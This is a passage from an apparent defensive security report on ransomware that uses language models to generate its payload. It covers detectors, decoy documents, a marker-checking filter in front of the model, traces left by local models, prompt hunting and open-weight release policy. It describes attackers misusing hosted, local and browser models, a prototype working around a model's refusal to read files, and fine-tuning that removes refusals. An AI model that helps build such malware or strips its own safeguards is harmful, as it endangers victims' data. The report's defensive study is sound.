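| Hand-written code | CryptoDrop detected all 492 samples | ShieldFS missed seven samples that encrypted fewer than 30 files each |
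| Model-written code | No test in these studies | One detailed run of Ransomware 3.0, without a ransomware detector |

In the top row, the number of files seems to matter a great deal by itself. CryptoDrop typically let ransomware encrypt ten files before stopping it, so an attack on nine files could finish first even if a person had written all the code. Kharraz and colleagues reported in 2016 that many ransomware samples already selected files by date, size or type to avoid detection. Ahmed and colleagues warn that detectors based on the volume of activity miss attackers who encrypt a few valuable files over a long period.

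A model makes selective attacks easier by picking out files whose names suggest they contain passwords, while older ransomware could choose recent files or spreadsheets. Nine well-chosen files may give an attacker as much leverage as thousands of random ones. However, a program with a hand-written payload could also use a model to choose files, so the advantage doesn't come from generating the code.

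The effect of generating the code is harder to isolate because no study has produced a result for the table's bottom left cell. The available evidence suggests that the effect is modest. DEFEAT handled most of the shuffled operations, and Roedig and colleagues' two behavioural rules caught all seven versions of their script, although both rules specified things that every version had to use.

Generating code also gives the defender more time. In the 2026 experiment, a complete attack with no defence in place took 177 seconds and 17 requests to a 20-billion-parameter model. The encryption phase took 78 of those seconds because the model needed three attempts. Conventional ransomware arrives with this code already tested. Each failed script gives EDR another program run to record and may leave error messages or half-finished files.

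### Decoys and access to sensitive files

If an attacker changes only a few files, counting changes won't help much, so defenders have to watch which files a program touches. Raz and colleagues recommend monitoring access to sensitive files and planting decoys.

Selectivity hides an attack from volume-based detectors, but it can also make the attack more likely to hit a decoy whose name makes it look valuable. Suppose a share has 288 files, two of them decoys, and ransomware picks ten at random. The chance that it picks at least one decoy is 1 − (278 × 277)/(288 × 287), or about 7%. Suppose instead that ten of the files look valuable, including both decoys, and a model picks seven of those ten. It misses both decoys with a probability of (3/10) × (2/9) = 1/15, so the chance of an alert is about 93%.

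The 2026 experiment placed two decoys among ten sensitive-looking documents. The decoys contained hidden marks in their text, and a filter between the ransomware and the model checked every request for these marks. The filter found a marked document after 63 seconds in one run and after 113 seconds in another, which used a different type of mark. Both times it blocked all further requests, and the ransomware stopped before encrypting anything. In a separate test with 100 unmarked texts, the filter raised no false alarms.

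Two successful runs are encouraging but don't establish a detection rate. More importantly, the filter works only if the model's operator installs it. Raz and colleagues designed it mainly for companies that provide hosted models. An organisation could add it to a model on its own network, but not to one that an attacker controls.

An ordinary decoy doesn't need the model operator's cooperation because the alert comes from the computer or file server that stores it. But backup software, search indexers and virus scanners open every file, so defenders have to exempt those programs or raise an alert only when a program changes the decoy. Alerting only on changes produces fewer false alarms, but it misses a program that only reads and copies the decoy.

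Alerts on real sensitive files work in much the same way, except that some people and programs have legitimate reasons to open them. If only the payroll system and three employees normally open the salary file, a new program reading it is worth investigating. The defender has to know in advance which files are sensitive, which is much harder on a shared drive that has been growing for fifteen years than it was in the experiments, where the researchers had planted the files themselves.

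*Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) groups decoys with Controlled Folder Access, a preventive Windows feature that lets only trusted programs change files in protected folders. The feature can stop an unfamiliar program at the first file without recognising a pattern. Adding a script interpreter to the trusted programs is risky because every script it runs would then have the same permission.

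### Scripts, interpreters and backups

Scanning a script just before it runs could stop an attack before any file changes, but the Windows Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI) depends on the application that runs the script to request the scan. Ransomware 3.0 has its own built-in Lua interpreter, and an attacker has no reason to make that interpreter request scans. AMSI is more useful when malware passes its scripts to an interpreter built into Windows, such as PowerShell.

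Restrictions on interpreters have the same limitation. An organisation can block PowerShell or Python for employees who don't need them, which would stop some malware that relies on these tools but not a program with a built-in interpreter. A rule that allows only approved programs to start would apply to that program, because it is itself unapproved. Such rules take a lot of work to maintain where employees often install new software, and developers usually need interpreters for their jobs.

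Building an interpreter into the malware also has a disadvantage for the attacker, because EDR can attribute all the file activity to one unknown program, whose lack of reputation counts against it. When PowerShell changes a file, EDR has to work out which script was responsible.

Backups limit the damage when detection fails or comes too late. ShieldFS combines the two, and it recovered even the files attacked by the seven samples it hadn't detected. Continella and colleagues estimated that it made file operations in normal use about 26% slower on average, and its copies took up to 14.7 gigabytes on the volunteers' machines. ShieldFS deletes its copies once it classifies a program as harmless, so the user can still lose the originals if that classification is wrong.

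The copies also have to be out of the ransomware's reach. Continella and colleagues note that, before encrypting, most of the recent families at the time deleted the copies Windows makes automatically. Organisations therefore need older backups that a compromised account can't change, as well as frequent ones for recent work.

Backups don't help if the attacker's goal is to steal data. On the simulated personal computer, both models sent the files out and left the originals unchanged. CryptoDrop's indicators would have had nothing to measure, because no document's type or entropy changed. Detecting theft depends more on who reads a file and where the data goes, and both are often normal. A decoy file that raises an alert when opened is one of the few measures here that work against both encryption and theft.

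### What one company's rules look for

Splunk, which makes software for searching security logs, has published detection rules for PromptLock. They show that such rules can work with little information about the generated code, but can also miss a lot. In the tests behind the rules, described in *PromptLock PoC Ransomware*, Splunk's researchers ran the malware on a Windows 11 virtual machine with 16 gigabytes of memory and a local copy of the 20-billion-parameter model. The model responded so slowly that some requests timed out. The researchers then submitted the malware's instructions by hand, and the encryption script they received needed minor changes before it worked.

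Splunk's *Analytics Story* lists six rules. Four raise an alert when a program or script appears in, or runs from, an unusual location such as a temporary folder. The other two concern curl, a common data transfer tool, and one of these covers uploads to a remote server. None of the six examines the generated Lua code, so they don't become outdated when the code changes. But they also don't look for changes to the victim's documents, and the curl rules can't detect uploads through other tools.

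The test report shows another rule, not among the six, that raises an alert if someone deletes at least 100 files of certain types. According to Splunk's *Windows High File Deletion Frequency*, a user clearing a folder of pictures can trigger it. An attack on nine or ten files would stay far below the threshold, and a program that overwrites files in place may not delete any.

The rule can also run too late. Splunk ships it disabled, and once enabled, it runs every hour by default. The whole attack in the 2026 experiment took less than three minutes. A rule like this helps an analyst work out what happened and check whether other machines are affected, but stopping the program requires something faster.

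### Why a good detector can still produce mostly false alarms

Lowering the threshold from 100 files to five would catch more of the attacks that target only selected files, but it would also flag many more people tidying their folders. Because attacks are so rare, even a much more accurate rule would raise many false alarms for each attack it caught.

Suppose the computers in a large organisation run 1,000,000 scripts in a month, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 99% of malicious scripts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones.

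| | Scripts | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 |

Only about one alert in 100 is real, although the detector classifies 99.9% of all scripts correctly. Catching 100% of malicious scripts instead of 99% would hardly change this. To make half of the alerts real, the developers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 0.001%.

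Published tests rarely come close to showing such a low rate. CryptoDrop raised one false alarm among 30 common applications, for the compression program 7-Zip. Even if it had raised none, 30 applications would be far too few. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 independent harmless runs without a false alarm, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 5%.

The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless activity researchers count. DEFEAT wrongly flagged 272 of 51,048 groups of harmless file events, and Ahmed and colleagues emphasise the resulting rate of 0.5%. But a simple filter had already discarded most of the 51,048 groups because they couldn't have been encryption. DEFEAT wrongly flagged 28% of the 956 harmless groups that remained. An organisation that compresses and backs up files all day will have more of these difficult cases than a test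 with 46 applications.

Combining indicators can reduce false alarms considerably. Scaife and colleagues reason that the chance of a harmless program triggering all three main indicators is the product of the three separate chances. If each were 1%, the product would be one in a million. This calculation assumes the indicators are independent, but they aren't quite, because a program that compresses a document changes its type, content and entropy at the same time. Still, none of the 30 applications, including 7-Zip, triggered all three.

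A decoy is a more independent second signal, since compressing files in one folder doesn't make a program more likely to open a decoy in another. Suppose seven of the ten malicious scripts touch a decoy, but only two of the 1,000 harmless scripts the detector flagged do. Analysts who check those nine alerts first will quickly find seven real attacks, but the other three will be among the remaining 1,000 or so alerts.

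## What traces does the model itself leave, and how can defenders use them?

Malware that generates its payload at runtime needs a model, software to run it, memory, processing power and instructions for the model. Defenders can detect the malware through any of these before it has any harmful code to run. The traces are easiest to spot when the malware brings its own model to an ordinary office computer, and hardest when the computer already has a model that people use every day.

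These traces supplement behavioural detection. According to Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), none of the 12 AI-related samples that reached its customers' computers required a new detection method.

### How much room a model takes up

A model's file consists almost entirely of its parameters, so its size in bytes is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by 8. Developers often use fewer bits per parameter to make a model smaller and faster, though this reduces its accuracy somewhat. At four bits each, 1.5 billion parameters take up 1.5 billion × 4/8 bytes, or 0.75 gigabytes (GB).

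| Parameters | 16 bits each | 8 bits each | 4 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 1.5 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 20 GB | 10 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 120 GB | 60 GB |

Real files are often somewhat larger because developers keep some parameters at higher precision.

The Ransomware 3.0 program is only about 10 megabytes, including its Lua interpreter. Raz and colleagues first tried building in a full compiler, but that made the program about 90 megabytes for each operating system. Even a 1.5-billion-parameter model would be 75 times the size of the finished program, and a 20-billion-parameter model would be 1,000 times its size. The Hacker News (2025) quotes ESET's estimate that PromptLock might otherwise have to download several gigabytes.

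A model also needs memory while it runs. On an office computer with 16 GB, a 10 GB model leaves only about 6 GB for the operating system and the employee's programs. SecurityWeek noted that typical computers lack the resources to run PromptLock's model, which is consistent with the time-outs in Splunk's test on a 16 GB machine. A 1.5-billion-parameter model would fit easily, but the one in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?* produced a working script in only about 5% of attempts. For now, a model small enough to go unnoticed on an ordinary office computer is usually too weak to write a payload reliably. This is less true of servers and of workstations with powerful graphics cards, and models of around 8 billion parameters could come closer to being both small enough and reliable enough.

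The load on the machine depends on the model's size too. A typical model has to read all its parameters from memory for each fragment of text it writes. If the memory supplies 50 GB per second, a 10 GB model can write at most five fragments per second, so a script of 500 fragments takes at least 100 seconds. A 0.75 GB model could finish in 7.5 seconds. (Some models, including PromptLock's, use only part of their parameters for each fragment and are therefore faster.)

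A minute or two at full load might attract attention on an office computer, but a few seconds won't. For *Living off the Local Model*, Fleshman and Lucas ran Chrome's built-in model on a laptop. It loaded about 3 GB into the graphics card's memory and took around 1.4 seconds per request, or 3.7 seconds without the graphics card. A video call or a badly written web page can cause as much activity.

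### Model files and the software that runs them

A large file's format and the software that opens it are more informative than its size alone, since videos, games and system updates can also take up several gigabytes. Splunk has detection rules that detect when a computer starts a known program for running local models, creates a file with a typical model extension, looks up the address of a site that distributes models, or connects to one.

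A detection rule based on file format can cover several products. Splunk's *From Discovery to Defense* explains that Ollama and LM Studio, a similar program, both use an engine called llama.cpp, which reads GGUF files. These files begin with the letters GGUF, so a scanner can recognise them even if someone has renamed them.

Splunk wrote these rules mainly to find "shadow AI", AI tools that employees use without their employer's approval. Most alerts will therefore come from employees using such tools, not from malware. At an accounting firm where nobody runs local models, an analyst can investigate every new model file. A software company might get dozens of alerts a day, and its analysts would first have to check which program created each file and what started that program.

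These rules don't help if the model is on the attacker's own server, and the amount of traffic won't stand out either. In the later experiment by Raz and colleagues, a complete attack exchanged 269 kilobytes with the model over about three minutes, which is less than the size of many photographs. Defenders have to consider where the traffic goes instead. In their first paper, Raz and colleagues recommended allowing connections only to trusted model providers and inspecting that traffic.

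This advice can be hard to follow because an attacker's server may look like any other website. A firewall can block the addresses of well-known providers, but to stop connections to an attacker's server, an organisation has to block every destination it hasn't approved. That is realistic for a payroll server that contacts three other systems, but much less so for a journalist's laptop.

### Searching for keys and prompts

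Malware that relies on a model usually contains the prompts it sends to the model, and analysts can search for these prompts in samples that people have already uploaded. In *LABScon25 Replay*, Delamotte and Bernadett-Shapiro describe how they and their SentinelLABS colleagues combined two kinds of search.

One was for the access keys that malware needs to use a hosted model. Providers give their keys recognisable patterns, so the team could write YARA rules to match them. They ran the rules on a year of VirusTotal uploads and found over 7,000 samples with more than 6,000 different keys. Paganini (2025) reports in *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* that most of the samples were ordinary programs that exposed a key, not malware.

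In the other search, the team looked for text structured like a prompt. Because many legitimate applications also contain prompts, they used a small language model to judge whether each prompt seemed malicious. They found MalTerminal and many other tools, including penetration-testing assistants, an agent that searched for information about people, and programs that used a model to find flaws in code or insert new ones.

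The files related to MalTerminal also included a scanner that used a model to check whether code was malicious. So a prompt about malware can come from someone trying to detect it, and an analyst still has to find out what the program does with the model's answer. The hunt could only find malware that someone had uploaded, so its results don't show how common this kind of malware is.

Malware that uses a local model doesn't need a provider's key, so defenders can't find it by searching for one. Searching for prompts still works, and analysts can add the filter for local model software that Fetterman describes.

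Attackers can encrypt prompts, much as early virus writers encrypted their code. But the malware has to decrypt a prompt before sending it to the model, so a sandbox that substitutes a stand-in for the model can record it. The recorded prompt partly makes up for the missing payload, since it describes in plain language what the payload should do. To capture later prompts, the sandbox may have to return code that works well enough for the malware to continue.

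A signature for the exact wording of a prompt is easy to evade, because rewording a sentence is even easier than rewriting a program. Classifying prompts by meaning, as SentinelLABS did, should be harder to evade. It also produces more false alarms, because a backup tool and data-stealing malware may both prompt a model for a script that copies every document in a folder.

### Marked documents and a filter in front of the model

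Requests may contain the victim's data as well as the attacker's instructions. Raz and colleagues used this in their March 2026 experiment, in which a filter stopped the ransomware by finding hidden marks in decoy documents.

They marked existing documents by replacing or adding characters without visibly changing the text, for instance by swapping ordinary spaces for characters that look the same. They also generated new documents in which the choice of words encoded the mark, and added invisible characters to those too.

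Each mark contained a 128-bit code calculated from a secret key. If the filter compares a random code with a list of 10 million valid ones, the chance of an accidental match is 10⁷/2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³². This makes coincidental false alarms practically impossible, which is true of few other signals available to defenders. An employee who pastes a decoy into a chatbot would still set off an alert, but the document would in fact have reached the model.

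| | No filter | Marks in existing documents | Marks in generated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocked the program after | – | 63.3 seconds | 112.8 seconds |
| Run ended after | 177 seconds | 66 seconds | 116 seconds |
| Requests to the model | 17 | 6 | 16 |
| Time to check the marked request | – | Under 1 millisecond | About 168 milliseconds |
| Files encrypted | Yes | None | None |

In the run that lasted almost 50 seconds longer than the other, the model needed five attempts to write a working script for the first step. The type of mark doesn't explain the difference in duration.

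Raz and colleagues estimate that a computer can mark 10,000 existing documents in under ten seconds, while generating 10,000 new ones takes 4 to 11 hours on a graphics card. Almost all the marks survived copying, pasting and the usual clean-up of text. The marks in word choice also survived 97% of tests simulating a deliberate attempt to strip out hidden characters. No mark survived a complete rewording, but rewording every stolen file would take an attacker time and could garble the passwords they wanted.

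The filter can recognise a document only if the malware sends the document's text to the model. In the detailed run from the 2025 paper, the model refused to write code that would read the files' contents, but the prototype still encrypted nine files it had picked from a list. A filter that only checked text for marks would have found nothing. The filter could also search for the names of decoys, since the prototype sent the model the list of files. A match would be weaker evidence, though, because coding assistants may send such lists for legitimate reasons.

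Above all, the requests have to pass through a point that the defender or a cooperating provider controls. A company can arrange this even for hosted models by requiring employees to connect through a company gateway. Raz and colleagues exclude an attacker's own model from their study but argue that the model's files, the load on the graphics card and unusual processes would be visible to security software. That holds only if the model is on the victim's machine rather than the attacker's server.

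### Models that came with the browser

A new model file is no longer a warning sign if it came with software the organisation chose. Fleshman and Lucas show that an intruder who already has access to a computer can misuse the language model built into its browser.

Chrome's model, Gemini Nano, takes up 2 to 4 GB. According to Google's *Model management in Chrome*, the browser downloads it the first time a feature that needs it is called, and tests the computer's graphics performance to choose a version. Two employees with the same browser may therefore have different models, or one may have none. Microsoft is adding similar functions to Edge, and some Windows computers have a local model that any application can use.

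Deleting the file isn't enough. Windows Central quotes the security researcher Alexander Hanff, who found that Chrome downloads it again. Administrators can use a policy instead, a setting that they apply to all the organisation's computers and that employees can't simply change back. Fleshman and Lucas compared four policies for Chrome:

| Policy | Stops all use of the model? | What legitimate users lose |
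|---|---|---|
| BuiltInAIAPIsEnabled, off | Yes | Web applications that use the browser's AI functions |
| GenAILocalFoundationalModelSettings, set to 1 | Yes, and deletes the model | Chrome's features that rely on the model |
| RemoteDebuggingAllowed, off | No | Automated control of the browser, for example to test websites |
| DeveloperToolsAvailability, set to 2 | No | Tools for inspecting and repairing web pages |

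The last two restrictions are not good ways to control the model, because they inconvenience developers but leave another way to reach it. None of the four applies by default.

The policy that deletes the model also works in Edge, and Windows Report's *You Can Now Block Automatic AI Model Downloads in Edge and Chrome* says it takes effect without restarting the browser. The US Defense Department's security guide for Chrome (reproduced by STIG Viewer, 2025) already required this setting in May 2025. Inspectors must record a deficiency if the setting is missing.

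However, turning the model off can make users less safe. In *How to disable the browser from downloading model files* (vvanglro hulk, 2025), Google's Thomas Steiner replied that Chrome had also begun using the model to detect scams. For a typical office, losing some scam protection could be the greater risk, because employees encounter scams all the time, whereas the misuse that Fleshman and Lucas describe comes from a research demonstration. That protection matters little on a server or a factory control computer, where nobody should be browsing the web.

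If the defender disables the built-in model, an intruder can still bring another one. But the intruder then has to download a large file and start unfamiliar software, and both leave traces that a built-in model doesn't.

### Inventories, access and logs

Fleshman and Lucas recommend that organisations keep an inventory of their local models and treat them like PowerShell, as a useful tool that intruders can also abuse. Splunk's rules for shadow AI can help compile the inventory. It should record where each model is, the software that runs it, the people who need it and the programs that normally send it requests. Analysts need to know which programs those are to tell whether a request is unusual.

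Access control is often weak on personal computers. Ollama, for example, accepts requests from other programs on the same machine without a password by default. An organisation can move its models to a central server that requires each user or application to identify itself. The organisation can then block a stolen account, as a provider would, and put a filter like the one from the marker study in front of the model. However, employees can no longer use the model offline, and text that used to stay on their computers crosses the network.

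A central server also makes logging easier. Oesch and colleagues recommend alerts for unusually many requests for code, requests that try to map a system, and use at odd hours. They also want organisations to share rules for recognising abuse of models, as organisations already do for network attacks. Splunk has worked on such detections using the logs of a local Ollama server and a tool that simulates attacks on language models.

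Some of these proposals would restrict legitimate work considerably. Oesch and colleagues propose blocking generated code that uses PowerShell, which many Windows administrators want a model to write. They also suggest an option to switch off code generation, which would suit an employee who only summarises reports but not a programmer. They haven't tested how many attacks or ordinary requests these measures would block.

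The logs should also record which program sent each request. Oesch and colleagues list the user, the time and session details, but malware running under an employee's account would appear in such a log as that employee. This matters for malware such as QUIETVAULT, which used the victim's own AI tools. When the logs don't identify the program, EDR records can often show which one connected to the model software at the time of the request.

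If the malware ran its scripts from memory, investigators won't find them on the disk, and a log of the model's answers may hold the only surviving copy. Some programs for running local models keep plain-text histories of requests and records of which model ran. Investigators can't count on these files, because requests from other software may not appear in the same history as a person's chats, and an intruder with enough access can delete them. Sending a copy of the log to another machine protects against deletion.

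Complete logs are sensitive because employees give models contracts, medical details and unfinished code, so an organisation that stores every request gives attackers more to steal. It can reduce this risk by restricting who may read the logs and deleting entries after a few weeks, but investigators won't have the deleted entries if they discover an intrusion months later.

Browser models are harder to monitor because organisations have no equivalent record of the requests. Fleshman and Lucas suggest indirect signs, such as a script interpreter starting the browser or model files in an unexpected place, but they did not check these signs against the logs of a working organisation. Web developers would regularly trigger the first sign, because software that tests websites also starts browsers from scripts. If an intruder uses the model only to analyse documents, there is even less to record,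 and defenders have to rely largely on alerts for access to sensitive files.

### What browser makers could change

Browser makers could provide some of the missing information. Fleshman and Lucas ask them to report to administrators which websites use the model and how often, and to show users when it is active, as browsers do for the camera and microphone. They also want each downloaded model to work only in the browser profile that downloaded it.

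Google closed Fleshman's report without a fix. Its security policy for Chrome excludes attackers who can already run programs as the user, because they can do anything the user can. This is a reasonable argument against building a barrier, since such an attacker could tamper with the browser or install another model. It is less convincing as an argument against recording the model's use, because a record can help investigators even if it doesn't stop the intruder.

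Android Authority reports that in February 2026 Google began to introduce a setting that turns off and removes the model, though not everyone has it yet. Organisations that keep the model still need a way to see who or what is using it.

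## What does this threat mean for decisions to release model weights?

Releasing one more large open-weight model probably adds little to the threat from malware that generates its payload. Attackers can already write file-encrypting code by hand, or generate it with models that anyone can download. The case for withholding weights is stronger for a model that is much better than public ones at finding security flaws. It could also become strong for small models if one can reliably write working code on an ordinary office computer.

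### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently gives up the control it would have over a hosted model. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) notes that a developer can ask download sites to stop distributing a model, but people who already have copies can keep them and pass them on.

Some monitoring remains possible if people use the model through a platform such as Hugging Face, and Kapoor and colleagues suggest that developers work with such platforms.

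Biasini found that the safeguards on hosted models stopped few of the attackers in the logs, so losing the ability to refuse requests when weights are released may matter less than it seems. Losing the ability to log use and shut down accounts is probably worse. Google could shut down the accounts behind PROMPTFLUX only because the malware used Google's model.

A developer who delays a release can still publish the weights later, but can't take them back once they are published. Waiting is most useful if something will happen in the meantime, such as a test result or a fix for a widespread flaw.

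### Marginal risk and the NTIA report

In early 2024, much of the argument about open models concerned whether they could help someone do harm. Kapoor and colleagues argued that this was the wrong comparison, because the same person might do as much harm with a search engine or a hosted model. They proposed estimating the marginal risk in six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
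2. Describe the risk that exists without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Six of seven earlier studies of misuse were incomplete when checked against these steps. Those six couldn't show an increased risk by themselves, though being incomplete didn't make them wrong.

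Kapoor and colleagues also applied the framework to software that finds vulnerabilities automatically. They judged the marginal risk to be low, partly because they knew of no attackers who had used open models successfully for this purpose. They assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools. They also wrote that malware needs a separate analysis and criticised researchers for lumping different cyber threats together.

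The US government took a similar view that summer. In *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, considered three options: restrict the publication of weights, monitor the models and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. It recommended monitoring and advised against restrictions "at this time". It wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and adopt targeted rules if necessary. However, NTIA acknowledged that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of the risks or respond to them.

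### Policy since 2024

President Biden ordered the NTIA report in an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025. Policy on open weights changed less than the revocation suggests. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models and left the decision to publish them to developers.

The government has since acquired some of the capacity NTIA wanted. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now tests open-weight models, including those from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, a hosted model that Anthropic had released four months earlier. CAISI published the assessment on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai released the weights. Such an assessment can help defenders prepare, but it comes too late to affect the release.

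Much of the recent US debate has been about Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI labs on its Entity List, a trade blacklist. An interagency panel later approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but Stan's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026) found that the government had still not listed the developers of Chinese open-weight models by October. In November, officials were considering a milder measure that would make US companies state publicly that they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).

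These measures would do little against malware, because a criminal won't comply with a disclosure rule and can download the weights from almost anywhere. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Rented computing power might be one for an attacker who needs a very large model, but an attacker whose model fits on a laptop doesn't need to rent any.

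Article 53 of the EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence from some of the Act's technical documentation requirements. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", whose developers must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

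The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each fragment of text. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion fragments of training text would need 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ calculations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The European Commission can also designate models below the threshold, but the presumption doesn't cover most models that fit on a personal computer.

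### The framework applied to generated payloads

The threat is quite narrow. The attacker already has a way into a computer and wants a model to write code that finds, copies or encrypts files, without relying on a provider that could interfere. Finding a new security flaw is a different task. An attacker can use such a flaw to get into the computer, but can also get in with a stolen password.

| What the attacker has | Routine code for handling files | New security flaws |
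|---|---|---|
| No model | Can write, copy or buy it | Possible for skilled people with conventional tools |
| A hosted model | Quick to generate, but the provider may log or block requests | The strongest models, with the tightest controls |
| Weights already public | Quick to generate without a provider | Increasingly possible with the best open models |
| One more release | Little extra, unless the model is unusually small and reliable | Possibly a lot, if no public model is as good |

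The risk from routine code is already high without any model. CryptoDrop's developers had 492 working ransomware samples in 2016, years before a language model could have written one. Existing behavioural defences mostly apply to generated payloads too.

A hosted model saves the attacker some of the work of writing code. Public weights let the attacker work without a provider, but an attacker can get most of that benefit by generating the code in advance and shipping the finished program. By July 2025, when CERT-UA reported PROMPTSTEAL, a public model with 32 billion parameters was already writing usable Windows commands for an attack.

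Once a public model can write malware code well enough, releasing a better one helps attackers little, because tasks such as encrypting a folder aren't getting harder. The release that matters most is therefore the first adequate model of a given size. Attackers with a server already have several adequate models to choose from, but one that can run unnoticed on an office computer may not have been released yet.

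Finding and exploiting flaws is different because better models keep making new attacks possible. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a later model from Z.ai, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. This was easier than finding an unknown flaw because the fixes gave the model a strong hint about where to look. Still, the result casts doubt on Kapoor and colleagues' conclusion that open models added little risk in this area.

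Defenders can adapt to generated payloads mostly with measures they need anyway. Software flaws are harder to deal with because defenders would have to deliver fixes to millions of computers faster.

The main uncertainties are how quickly small models will improve and how representative the few known cases are.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the open-weight models GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B in August 2025. Testing whether they refused harmful requests would have been of limited use, because attackers can train such models further. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, as a capable attacker might. They assumed that the attacker had machine learning expertise and at least a million dollars for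 computing, but could not build such a model from scratch.

Wallace and colleagues trained the model for cybersecurity on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into or decodes something to find hidden text. The model had a terminal with security tools and could browse the web, except for pages with the solutions. The researchers kept the professional-level challenges for the final test and also tested the model on five cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attack takes many steps.

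The extra training raised the score on professional challenges only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss beat o3, OpenAI's hosted model. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the five ranges without hints. Other ways of improving performance, such as letting the model choose between several possible next steps, added no more than four percentage points.

Training away the refusals made no difference in these tests because the original model had never refused. It failed mostly because it misjudged time limits, had trouble with its tools or gave up on promising approaches too soon, and these problems had little to do with security.

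An attacker could also let the model keep trying. Wallace and colleagues estimated that to solve 75% of the professional challenges, the model would need 367 attempts at each. That may be feasible for someone using their own server to search public source code for flaws, but on a live network each failed attempt could alert the defender.

The study is reasonable evidence that gpt-oss didn't give attackers a dangerous new ability to break into networks in 2025. It is weak evidence about generated payloads, because none of the cyber tests measured how well the model writes routine file-handling code. ESET found PromptLock, which used the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss, in the same month. That doesn't contradict the study, since a model can fail every cyber range and still write a script that encrypts a folder.

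The comparison was also incomplete. Estimating marginal risk calls for comparing gpt-oss with other open-weight models. Wallace and colleagues did this in biology, but in cybersecurity they compared it only with o3. They tested the 120-billion-parameter model because it was more capable, which makes sense for a worst case, but the smaller model is closer to what malware could use on a victim's machine.

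Wallace and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was small but cautioned that their results were noisy. They also recommended considering the absolute risk. Suppose the best public model writes a working payload in 40% of attempts, and each of the next ten releases adds four percentage points. The last model would succeed 80% of the time, even though every developer could truthfully report a small marginal risk.

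### How far behind are public models now?

Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures their lag by finding when a proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. The leading open-weight model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Moonshot published Kimi's weights on November 4. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so by December 3 it was 93 days.

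Amazon's Ergo, whose weights came out on December 1, scored highest among American open-weight models, matching the score of a proprietary model from 175 days earlier. Raschka points out that companies may have reached these scores sooner with models they kept private.

Other organisations measure cyber skills separately. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests of GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks and on cyber ranges. One range simulated a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched hosted models from four months earlier on the short tasks, and got about as far on that range as a hosted model from almost seven months earlier. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports the lag for GLM-5.3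 on an index from the research organisation Epoch AI.

In December, AISI tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new ranges with stronger security. It performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a hosted model that Anthropic released in June (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). It did so even though Moonshot had removed hacking data before publishing the weights (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

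| Measure | Open-weight model | Lag behind proprietary models |
|---|---|---|
| General ability (Raschka) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |
| General ability (Raschka) | Amazon Ergo | 175 days at release |
| Cyber skills (AISI, July) | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills (Barry) | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Cyber skills (AISI, December) | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 months |

Open models may lag further behind closed models than public tests suggest. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of four to six months if the test data is public, but eight to ten months if it is private. One possible reason is that developers can train for a public test, even unintentionally.

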